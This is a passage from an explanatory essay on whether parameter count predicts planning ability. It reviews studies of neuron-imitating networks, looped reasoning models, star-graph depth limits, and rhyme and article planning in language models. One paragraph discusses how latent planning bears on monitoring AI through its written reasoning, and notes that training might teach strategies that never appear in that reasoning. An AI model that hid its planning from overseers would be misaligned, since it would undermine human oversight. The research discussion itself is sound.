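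The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own centre, ELSC, puts the equivalent of one neuron at 600 to 900 simple units, and Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) puts it at about 1,000. London told Quanta that this does not make a biological neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist who was not involved, pointed out that the study compares one model with another, and a real neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out.

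Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that their training did not find. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) later reported a much smaller one. It has components that resemble parts of a real neuron, such as memories that fade over time, and it matched the firing of a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron with a few thousand parameters, where the earlier kind of network had needed millions. The number of parameters needed to match one cell therefore depends on the design of the network that imitates it.

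Even the smaller figure does not measure how much the neuron can learn. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that only the first layer of their network corresponds to synapses that change with experience, while the later layers describe how this type of cell combines its inputs and stay fixed. Multiplying a raven's 1.2 billion pallial neurons by the number of parameters needed to imitate each one would therefore count the same fixed parameters once for every neuron.

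The imitation method also suggests that the amount of processing a neuron does varies between species. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a network of any given depth predicts human neurons less accurately than rat neurons. The human cells have larger dendritic trees and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

### Two brain-based estimates from 2020

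Two reports from 2020 compared brains with computers mainly by computation instead of parameters. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the computation needed. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the report, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain.

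Networks with very different parameter counts can reach this figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it does not determine a parameter count. An ordinary transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A network with 100 trillion parameters, a common rough figure for the number of synapses in a human brain, would therefore reach 10¹⁵ operations per second at five tokens a second, and a network with one trillion parameters would do so at 500.

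Ajeya Cotra used estimates of this sort to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Her draft report estimated how much computation such a system would need for each second of thinking, and how much more training data it would need as its parameter count grew. It then combined six hypotheses, each based on a different biological comparison. According to Epoch AI, Cotra allowed a 10% chance that all six greatly underestimated the computation required.

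Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the Bio Anchors report with predicting the current AI boom but judges that its main forecast, centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". The forecast also depended on assumptions about training data and future prices of computation, so its failure is not much evidence for or against any particular pairing of parameters with synapses.

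### Unused parameters, stored facts and better training

Parameter counts can also mislead when both systems are artificial, partly because some networks use only a small part of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the weights belong to separate groups called experts, and the network selects a few groups for each token. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reported in October that the preview of Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters for the released version, about 5% of the total.

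This mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an active parameter count, so it has two brain sizes if parameter count is the counterpart of brain size. The total limits how much the model can store, while the active count determines how much computation it does per token. Neuron counts have a similar problem with the elephant, whose total is very large because of its cerebellum. The active count seems more relevant to a single planning decision, but experts that are idle for one token may be essential for the next.

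Parameters also store facts, which need not help with planning. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they can store by training transformers on random data. Random sequences have no pattern, so a network can only predict them by memorizing them. As the amount of data increased, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, 7 million parameters can hold about 3 megabytes.

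The number of bits a model can memorize per parameter varies with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found about 2 bits per parameter with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 for small transformers that had to memorize random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that a network would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, with 100 passes through the data. Much of a trillion-parameter model's size may therefore be used to store memorized information.

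Morris and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary text and found that they memorized until their capacity was full, then began to generalize. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that limited size favours compressed policies. But a compressed policy may be as simple as "turn towards the stream", so even a network that generalizes well does not necessarily plan.

Networks of the same size can also differ in ability because training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. If one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, their results on B allow a comparison on the rest. From these scores, they estimated how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given ability. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly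 consistent with them.

Training computation depends on both parameter count and the amount of data, so greater efficiency can mean a smaller network with the same ability. A plot of planning ability against parameter count for models from several years will therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of better training. The same difficulty arose in Lind's simulations of ravens and apes.

### How many steps before acting?

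Parameter count also leaves out serial computation, the steps that a network has to perform one after another because each depends on the result of the last. Compare a 24-layer network that runs once with a block of two layers that runs 48 times, with the output of each run feeding the next:

| | 24 layers, run once | Two layers, run 48 times |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at width 512 | 75 million | 6.3 million |
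| Layers with their own weights | 24 | 2 |
| Layers in sequence before acting | 24 | 96 |

The looped network has one-twelfth of the parameters, but it can carry out four times as many steps before it acts, using four times the computation. Suppose extending an imagined route through a maze by one move takes two layers. The 24-layer network can then look 12 moves ahead, and the looped network 48. If the food is 30 moves away, only the looped network can trace the whole route.

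The advantage of the 24-layer network is that each layer has its own weights. Its first layers can find the walls, the next can locate the food and the rest can compare routes. The looped network has to do all of this with the same two layers, although its activations can keep track of which stage it has reached. It will therefore tend to do well when repeating one procedure solves the problem, and less well when the problem needs many different procedures.

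A network can sometimes reduce the number of serial steps by working in parallel. In a corridor without forks, it could work out where one move leads from every cell at once. It could then combine these results in pairs to find where two moves lead, then four, then eight. Five rounds would cover 32 moves, and the 24-layer network has enough layers for 12 rounds. But the network has to learn this shortcut in training. The shortcut is also harder to use if moves change the maze, for example by pushing a box into a corridor, because the result of one stretch of moves then depends on earlier moves.

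A language model can also gain serial steps by writing out its reasoning, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. If a 24-layer model writes ten tokens of working before its answer, it runs 11 times, and the answer can depend on a chain of up to 264 layers instead of 24. Reusing activations from earlier tokens does not by itself lengthen the chain, because a layer can only use what lower layers have produced.

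A written token carries little information from one run to the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most 17 bits, whereas a looped network passes on all 512 numbers for every token. However, people can read the written steps, while a loop's intermediate steps are activations.

Brains are more like the looped network. Neurons often send signals back to the neurons that supplied their input, so the same cells can take part in many successive steps. If one step takes 10 milliseconds, an animal that pauses at the fork for two seconds has time for 200 steps. The number of neurons does not by itself limit how long this can continue, although errors may build up as the animal looks farther ahead.

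### Small looped networks

Two networks from 2025 show how far reuse can go. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million parameters. Its tests included Sudoku, finding the best path through 30 × 30 mazes, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid.

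HRM has two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaces them with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), TRM starts with the puzzle, an initial answer and a list of intermediate results. It updates the intermediate results several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 steps.

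*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* gives the settings that determine how many layers HRM and TRM run in sequence on an ARC-AGI puzzle. In one improvement step, HRM completes two cycles, each with two updates of the faster module and one of the slower. If each module has four of HRM's eight layers, the step runs 24 layers in sequence. TRM completes three cycles per step, each with four updates of the intermediate results and one of the answer. Each update runs two layers, for a total of 30.

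| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reported parameters | 27 million | 7 million |
| Layers in sequence, one step | 24 | 30 |
| Layers in sequence, 16 steps | 384 | 480 |
| ARC-AGI-1, developers' own score | 41% | 45% |

TRM has about a quarter of HRM's parameters, but it runs a longer chain of computation and scores slightly higher. Jolicoeur-Martineau also reports that TRM beat most large language models on ARC-AGI with less than 0.01% of their parameters, though it scored only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

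*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that were not available online. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, run in the same outer loop, came within about 5 percentage points, so the two-module design contributed little. The outer loop contributed much more. Going from one improvement step to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score, with no change in the number of parameters.

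Much of this benefit came from training. When ARC Prize tested networks with only one pass through the puzzle, those trained with up to 16 improvement steps scored over 15 points higher than those trained with one. Both groups had the same number of parameters and did the same amount of serial computation during the test, so neither quantity explains the difference.

The small parameter counts are also less remarkable than they look. HRM trains on a puzzle's example pairs in advance. When it solves the puzzle, it receives an identification code in place of those pairs and looks the code up in an embedding table. When ARC Prize trained HRM on example pairs from only the evaluation puzzles, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's performance therefore comes from training on examples from the puzzles it has to solve, and it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training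 data.

Training also adjusts the numbers in the embedding table. The original set-up had 960 puzzles and up to 1,000 altered versions of each, such as rotations, each with its own code. If every code has a list of 512 numbers, the table holds up to about 490 million numbers, 18 times the reported parameter count. The reported 27 million cannot include the table's numbers, since the eight layers alone account for about 25 million.

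*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original work on TRM left it unclear how much of the model's performance came from its design, from extra computation at test time, and from information specific to the puzzles. A language model has to work out each puzzle from its examples and can also do many other things, so comparing its size with TRM's is weak evidence of how many parameters general reasoning requires. Large models have since overtaken both networks on ARC-AGI-1. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model of that name.

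Networks trained on the same grid puzzles provide better evidence for loops. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared HRM with four other designs over 16 steps. The looped designs corrected more cells as the steps went on, while a plain transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. Repeated correction is not necessarily planning, because a network could fix each Sudoku cell by checking it against its row and column, without comparing the consequences of different choices. But a network that plans could use the extra steps to look farther ahead.

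### Is there a counterpart of relative brain size?

For a network, the nearest equivalent of the biologists' correction for body size may be to leave out the embedding table, which handles input and output. This makes a large difference for the small text network above, where the table holds half the parameters. In a very large model, the table usually holds only a small share, so leaving it out hardly affects the comparison.

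Another candidate is the number of parameters per unit of training data. It resembles the ratio of brain to body size, but a high value may indicate less planning capacity, because a network that can memorize more of its data gains less from learning to plan. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 10 million parameters can store 36 million bits. If its training data contain 20 million bits, it can memorize all of them without learning a general procedure. If they contain 400 million bits, it can memorize less than a tenth and does better by finding patterns.

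A researcher could instead estimate how much of a network's capacity is left after accounting for the facts it has memorized. Suppose that a network with a billion parameters stores 1.5 billion bits of facts. If each parameter can hold 3.6 bits, 58% of the network's capacity is left. At 2 bits per parameter, 25% is left, and at 0.78 bits the stored facts would exceed the network's capacity. The result depends on a constant that varies nearly fivefold between studies. The same parameters may also help with both facts and procedures, much as Barton and Barrett doubt that anyone can separate a brain's "cognitive" neurons from the rest. The remaining capacity may also be unused rather than devoted to procedures.

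Experimenters who train their own networks can avoid most of this by giving every network the same inputs, outputs and training data, and varying the number of parameters separately from the number of loops. Biologists comparing ravens with chimpanzees cannot remove the differences between the animals' bodies.

For most commercial models, however, outsiders don't know even the uncorrected parameter count, because developers of closed models rarely disclose it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates it from how much factual knowledge a model has, since larger models tend to store more facts. These estimates could be reasonable, but they would be a poor basis for testing whether size predicts planning. If models that know more facts also do better on planning tasks, perhaps because more training improves both, planning would correlate with estimated size even if the true sizes were all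 the same.

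## Latent planning in language models of different sizes

Some developers publish their models' parameters and release the same model in several sizes. Researchers can use these models to test whether those with more parameters do more latent planning, planning that happens in a network's activations and doesn't appear in its output. Some tests are puzzles that the model must solve without writing out intermediate steps. Others use ordinary text in which an earlier word has to fit a later one.

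### A maze shaped like a star

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps a model can work out before it writes anything. Their puzzle is a star graph, which has a central node and several branches of equal length. The model has to name the first node on the way from the centre to the end of one branch. Here is a small example with three branches:

| Branch | Nodes, starting from the centre |
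|---|---|
| First | 7, 12, 4, 9 |
| Second | 7, 3, 15, 8 |
| Third | 7, 20, 1, 6 |

Instead of this layout, the model gets only a shuffled list of connected pairs: 15–8, 7–20, 4–9, 12–4, 3–15, 1–6, 7–3, 20–1, 7–12. If the centre is 7 and the target is 8, the correct answer is 3. One way to find it is to start from the target. Node 8 is connected to 15, which is connected to 3, which is connected to the centre.

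Nothing about node 3 itself marks it as the right answer. Nodes 12, 3 and 20 each appear in two pairs, all the branches have the same length, and the numbers and the order of the pairs are random. A model that doesn't follow the connections can only guess, and will be right a third of the time. Xu and colleagues count one step for each connection between the centre and the target, so this puzzle has a planning depth of three. They left out puzzles with a depth of two because the answer would then be directly connected to the target, and the model could copy it.

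A correct answer shows that the model linked several facts internally, but not that it compared several routes. Only one path leads back from the target, so a network can trace it without working out where nodes 12 and 20 lead. *Portia* spiders may choose a walkway in the same way, by following it backwards from the prey. Xu and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned the task, and its attention seemed to follow the correct branch backwards, at least with three or more branches. The star graph therefore measures something that deep planning requires, but is an incomplete test of planning as defined here.

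Guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here *k* is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 on average and perfect performance scores 1. A model that gets 70% right has a skill of 0.4 if there are two branches, but 0.67 if there are ten.

They then calculate how likely it is that guessing would do at least as well. If a model gets *n* of *N* puzzles right, it passes when

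$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^i \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{N-i} \le 10^{-5}$$

With ten branches and 100 puzzles, for example, guessing gets about 10 right, and a model needs 26 to pass. Xu and colleagues tried two, three, four, five and ten branches, and credited a model with a given depth if it passed with any of these.

### Two more steps for 20,000 times the parameters

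Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned several existing language models (trained them further on the new task), including Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each training run, every puzzle had the same depth and number of branches, and the model got feedback only on its final answer. If a model learned one depth, the researchers started again from the original model with puzzles one step deeper.

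| Model | Parameters | Training puzzles and passes through them | Greatest depth learned | Numbers of branches learned at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 1.6 million | 100,000, 500 times | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 10,000, once | 3 | All five |
| Qwen 3-8B | 8 billion | 10,000, once | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 billion | 2,000, once | 4 | All five |
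| Qwen 3-32B | 32 billion | 2,000, once | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 100, ten times | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Qwen 3-32B has 20,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer but learned only two more steps. Qwen 2.5-7B has over 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer and learned no more steps than it did.

Size had a much greater effect on the number of branches a model could handle. With ten branches, the small transformer didn't even learn to name one of the centre's neighbours, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved the puzzles perfectly at the same depth. Large graphs did not cause the language models' failures. GPT-4o solved puzzles with ten branches of three nodes each (31 nodes in total) but failed with two branches of six (13 nodes).

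The smallest and largest models differ in more than size. The small transformer trained only on these puzzles, while the others had already trained on huge amounts of text. The larger models also had far less training on the puzzles. The small transformer processed 50 million, counting repeats, and Qwen 3-32B processed 2,000. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might have pushed the limit further, though they think this unlikely because performance fell so abruptly from nearly perfect to guessing.

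The four Qwen models allow a fairer comparison:

| | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3 | 4 steps | 5 steps |

Within each generation, a model with at least four times the parameters learned one more step, even when trained on a fifth as many puzzles. Moving from the older generation to the newer one also added a step, with little or no change in size, so Alibaba's changes between the two generations mattered about as much as quadrupling the number of parameters.

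Chance may also have influenced these results. Qwen 3-32B learned five steps with four or five branches but not with two, which should be easier. GPT-4o learned five steps with every number of branches except four. If a training run can miss a solution the model could learn, a difference of one step between models is weak evidence that their planning capacity differs.

Enlarging the small transformer didn't help either. Xu and colleagues gave it 16 or 32 layers instead of 8, more attention heads (parallel parts of the attention step), or up to four times the width. None of these versions learned four steps. The original had learned three steps with five branches, but the widest version, which would have about 16 times as many parameters, failed at that task.

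Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, so they prompted it instead, with its written reasoning switched off. It reached seven steps with three solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) and five with none. Fine-tuning had always worked at least as well as few-shot prompting for the other models, so they treat seven as a minimum for what GPT-5.4 could learn.

Even the figure of five depends on how strict the test is. At six steps without examples, GPT-5.4 had an average skill of 0.19, equivalent to about 207 correct answers out of 500, while guessing would give 138. This still counted as a failure because the model took only 100 puzzles for each number of branches and didn't pass for any number of branches. A model's recorded depth is therefore the last step at which it performed clearly above chance, and it may have some ability beyond that.

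### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A model may fail at six steps because it cannot carry out six steps internally, or because it never learned a way to do so in training. Xu and colleagues call the second a failure of discovery, and most of their evidence supports that explanation.

Language models trained directly on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But the best models trained only on five-step puzzles could solve some with up to eight. The models were therefore capable of planning eight steps, but they learned to do so only by training on easier puzzles.

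The small transformer gives an even clearer example. Xu and colleagues trained it to write out the whole path from the target back towards the centre, then removed the written steps one at a time so that it had to do more of the work internally. With two branches, it learned to solve six-step puzzles without writing any steps. The same 1.6-million-parameter network had managed only three steps when it had to find a method by itself. However, with three or more branches, the gradual method failed at four steps, so the network's capacity to execute a strategy was limited too.

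Larger models also had trouble with execution. When Qwen 2.5-7B faced puzzles deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes farther along the correct branch, such as 15 instead of 3 in the example above. The model seemed to have worked backward from the target and stopped too soon.

Discovery is hard because a partial solution doesn't improve performance. Suppose a network has learned to trace two connections back from the target, but every training puzzle requires six. It still can't determine which of the centre's neighbours to choose, so it does no better than a network that has learned nothing. If the training also includes short branches, tracing two connections is enough to solve some puzzles, and the network can then learn to trace more. This is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described. The bumblebees that needed an extra reward for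 moving the first tab faced a similar problem.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which mixed easy and hard puzzles, got much better results from tiny networks. It trained a transformer with six layers and an internal width of 16 to find the next node on a route through a graph. The routes could branch and rejoin, and the number of steps required was spread evenly up to 20. The network learned to solve almost all of the puzzles. When the training puzzles had no more than 12 steps, it could also solve puzzles with 13 or 14 steps, but no more.

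Six layers are enough for 20 steps because the network can combine several connections at each layer. Saparov and colleagues reconstructed its algorithm by altering parts of its attention and its input and recording what changed. For each node, the network stores which others can be reached from it. If it has stored that 5 is reachable from 3, and 3 from 1, it can combine these facts to find that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance can therefore double at each layer, as in the corridor without forks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction with the same kind of doubling for networks that write out their search.

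The ceiling that Xu and colleagues found is therefore not a limit on what transformers can represent. A shortage of layers probably doesn't explain it either, since Qwen 3-32B has 64.

Mixing depths is a plausible reason for the studies' different results, but the studies also differed in other ways. Saparov and colleagues trained their network on 883 million newly generated puzzles, while the other small transformer was trained repeatedly on the same 100,000. Their network could also use information from anywhere in the list of connections, whereas an ordinary language model can use only what came earlier. An experiment that changed only the mix of depths would test whether that alone explains the difference.

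Saparov and colleagues also tested the effect of size by training networks with widely varying numbers of parameters on graphs of 31 nodes. Larger networks made the first improvements faster, but size had no clear relation to how much training a network needed to learn the full task. A network of fixed size became less likely to learn the task at all as the graphs grew. When the networks could write out their search, larger ones learned from fewer examples, but they used so much more computation per example that they had no overall advantage. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

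Writing out the steps also helped greatly in the star-graph study. After training to write out the path, all the fine-tuned Qwen models could solve 20-step puzzles almost perfectly, and they learned this in only about 20 parameter updates. Xu and colleagues see this as encouraging for monitoring AI systems through their written reasoning, because models that can't discover long plans internally will have to write them down where people can read them. But this holds only if training doesn't teach the strategy in some other way. Ordinary training data contain easy and hard versions of many problems, and the result from mixed depths shows how much this could help models learn the strategy.

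### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

When a language model writes text, some word choices depend on what comes later. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the word "an" is correct only because the next word begins with a vowel. A model that writes "an" may have already selected "accountant".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used sentences like this to test Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It defines latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which the paper calls forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write preceding text that makes the later word fit, which the paper calls backward planning.

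The second condition excludes many cases where a model merely has information about a later word. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas". But "is" would be the natural next word whatever the capital was called, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't affect the choice of "is".

The models differed sharply by size:

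| Parameters | Writes "an" where it is correct | Representations of the later word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Active much more when the model gets "an" right |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Active whether or not it gets "an" right |

The smaller models could fail even when they had the necessary facts. In another task, they had to complete a sentence about how many animals were left after some had gone. They could work out that the answer was 1, but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

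To find representations of later words, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, extra networks that translate the activity of a model's layers into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each corresponds to one concept, such as accounting. When they switched off the features for the later word, the models became less likely to write "an" correctly. When they made those features five times as strong in sentences the models had got wrong, the models became much more likely to write "an". This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not help.

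The feature for "accountant" favours "an" largely through intermediate features, including some that favour "a" or "an", rather than directly because the two words often appear together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the feature while preventing the model's other features from responding. The effect on "an" was then much weaker.

This is good evidence that a representation of a later word can guide an earlier choice. But the planning is very shallow, usually only one word ahead, and the model may not have compared "accountant" with any other ending. The models also did worse in Spanish, when they had to choose between the articles "el" and "la" to match a later noun.

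### Rhymes

A rhyming couplet allows a model to plan farther ahead, since the word that has to rhyme comes at the end of the second line. A model could choose that word before starting the line and write towards it, or it could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end.

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models the first lines of 985 couplets. The model with 14 billion parameters produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time and at least matched the vowel about 80% of the time, and the smaller models did worse.

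Even the largest model seemed to work out the rhyme mostly near the end of the line. Its features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active partway through the second line and caused it to retrieve the sound at the end of the first. Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters often switched to the new rhyme, which meets the condition for forward planning. However, the wording they produced with the altered features did not prepare for the new rhyme. They were about as likely to produce that rhyme after the original wording as after the new wording.

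They did find a few features that favoured a particular word slightly before it was due, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When they strengthened such features as a model continued a simple story, larger models were more likely to produce a whole phrase that suited the word, but few outputs contained one.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training models to predict text does little to reward planning ahead. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction still starts from the correct text, so the model doesn't have to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, might reward planning more, but this experiment did not test it.

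Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared 14 models from the Qwen 3, Google Gemma 3 and Meta Llama 3 families. They first trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. They compared the results with probes at the second line's first word to check that the line break was special. The line break's advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma 3, for instance, it rose from 11 percentage points with 1 billion parameters to 38 with 27 billion.

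They then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. Suppose the first line ends in "fright", and the model would normally end the next with "night". The researchers replaced the model's activations at one position with those from a version of the first line ending in "fear". If the second line then ended in a word like "appear", the activations at that position were helping to choose the rhyme. The table shows the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme for seven of the models.

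| Model | Replacing the last word's activations | Replacing the line break's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the line break to produce the rhyme. In its early layers, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. From around layer 30, replacing the activations at the line break changed it instead. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer from the last word to the line break to five attention heads. The other models kept using the last word of the first line, even when a probe could decode the rhyme from the line break.

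The largest Llama model made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break, although it has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Gemma model. A researcher who used only probes would have missed this and concluded that planning for rhymes grows with size in all three families.

The patching result rests on only five pairs of first lines, although Ma and Rui generated 100 second lines per model and position. They also measured the rhyme but not whether the model chose the preceding words to set it up. Gemma may carry the required sound forward to the line break and still write the rest of the line without planning a particular ending.

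### Planning in a small model

A couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" made latent planning in language models well known. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it began the second line. The model normally ended the line with "a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed its representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is closer to a comparison of alternatives than the choice of "an" is, because the model had two candidate endings available at once.

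In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues tried the same couplet on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The rhyme is just as good, but the features for "habit" had no effect until the model was about to write that word. It appeared to combine features for the right sounds with features related to compulsion, which the phrase "had to grab it" had activated.

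Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning only if suppressing it early removes a later word and changes both the next word and at least one in between. Otherwise, the feature may only help to choose the later word when the model reaches it, which they call improvisation.

By the same test, Gemma-2-2B did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which the model had to write as 1 because the programming language counts from zero. The model already represented that 1 when it was choosing the comma that would let it add the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer worked. In other tasks, and sometimes a few words later in the same task, the model improvised.

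A model with 2 billion parameters can use a later word to guide earlier ones in code, while a Qwen model with 1.7 billion never writes "an". This is a reason not to treat 14 billion parameters as a general threshold for latent planning, but it doesn't show that code is easier to plan, because the two models come from different families. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn separate planning mechanisms for separate tasks, starting with those that are common in training or that most improve their predictions.

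Size also can't explain the difference between the two versions of Gemma-2-2B that Nainani and colleagues compared. The base version had only its original training on text, while the instruction-tuned version had also learned to follow instructions. Among the tasks that the instruction-tuned version could solve, the base version consistently solved those that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. It did show some planning, so the extra training seems to have improved an existing ability.

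### How far ahead, and how many alternatives?

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compared different tasks using small transformers with the same design. These included continuing strings that followed the rules of an invented grammar and writing out a path between two nodes of a graph.

The researchers summarized the network's activations from just before it began its answer, and measured how much information these summaries shared with its later activations. In the grammar task, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token after the first. A larger network with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline. In the path-finding task, much more of the information lasted to the end of the path. With short paths, the early activations had more information about the second node to choose than about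 the first, which might happen if the network were working backwards from the goal.

How far ahead a network prepares can therefore depend more on the task than on the network's size. A researcher who tests several models on a task that rarely rewards looking ahead may learn little about how far ahead any of them could look.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether the networks kept track of alternatives. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. On short paths, the activations before the answer contained six to eight times as much information about the correct path the network didn't take as about the decoy. On longer paths, they contained 1.5 to 1.8 times as much.

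This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a network considers several possible routes. But the study didn't test whether changing the information about the unused path would change the choice, and it doesn't treat shared information as a direct measure of planning. The network could mark all the nodes that connect the start to the goal, and so have information about both correct paths, without comparing them.

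### Size within and between families

Several of these results show how much models with the same number of parameters can differ when they are trained differently.

| Comparison | Difference in parameters | Difference in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, learning alone or with gradual removal of written steps | None | 3 or 6 steps with two branches |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-32B | Little or none | 4 or 5 steps |
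| Gemma-2-2B before and after learning to follow instructions | None | Better performance afterwards on tasks that involve planning |
| Small transformer and Qwen 2.5-7B | Over 4,000 times | 3 steps in both |
| Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion | 2.6 times | Only the smaller uses the rhyme at the line break |

Parameter count is more informative within a model family. Larger Qwen models learned deeper star graphs than smaller ones of the same generation, and they used "an" correctly more often. Chappell drew a similar conclusion about absolute brain size from the cylinder task. Related models share much of their design and training, so a difference in their performance is more likely to be due to size.

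Even within a model family, the evidence is limited, because most of it comes from Qwen and each comparison includes only a few models. Developers may also change the training data or methods between sizes, and outsiders can't retrain the models to separate these effects from the effect of size. The exception is an experiment in which Saparov and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the same kind of puzzle. The larger networks did not clearly need less training, but all the networks were tiny, and a benefit might appear only at much larger sizes.

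The tasks also measure different things. A model could learn to trace a long path backwards in a star graph without learning to choose "an" before "accountant". Success on either task shows that later steps or words influence an earlier choice, but not that the model compared the outcomes of several actions, as search requires.

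## Evidence of internal search in game-playing networks

The best evidence that a trained network compares possible routes comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Researchers can read the network's planned moves, change them, and trace how it builds a route and discards it when the route is blocked.

### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves one square at a time and wins when every box is on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target can also make a level impossible if that box then blocks another box's path.

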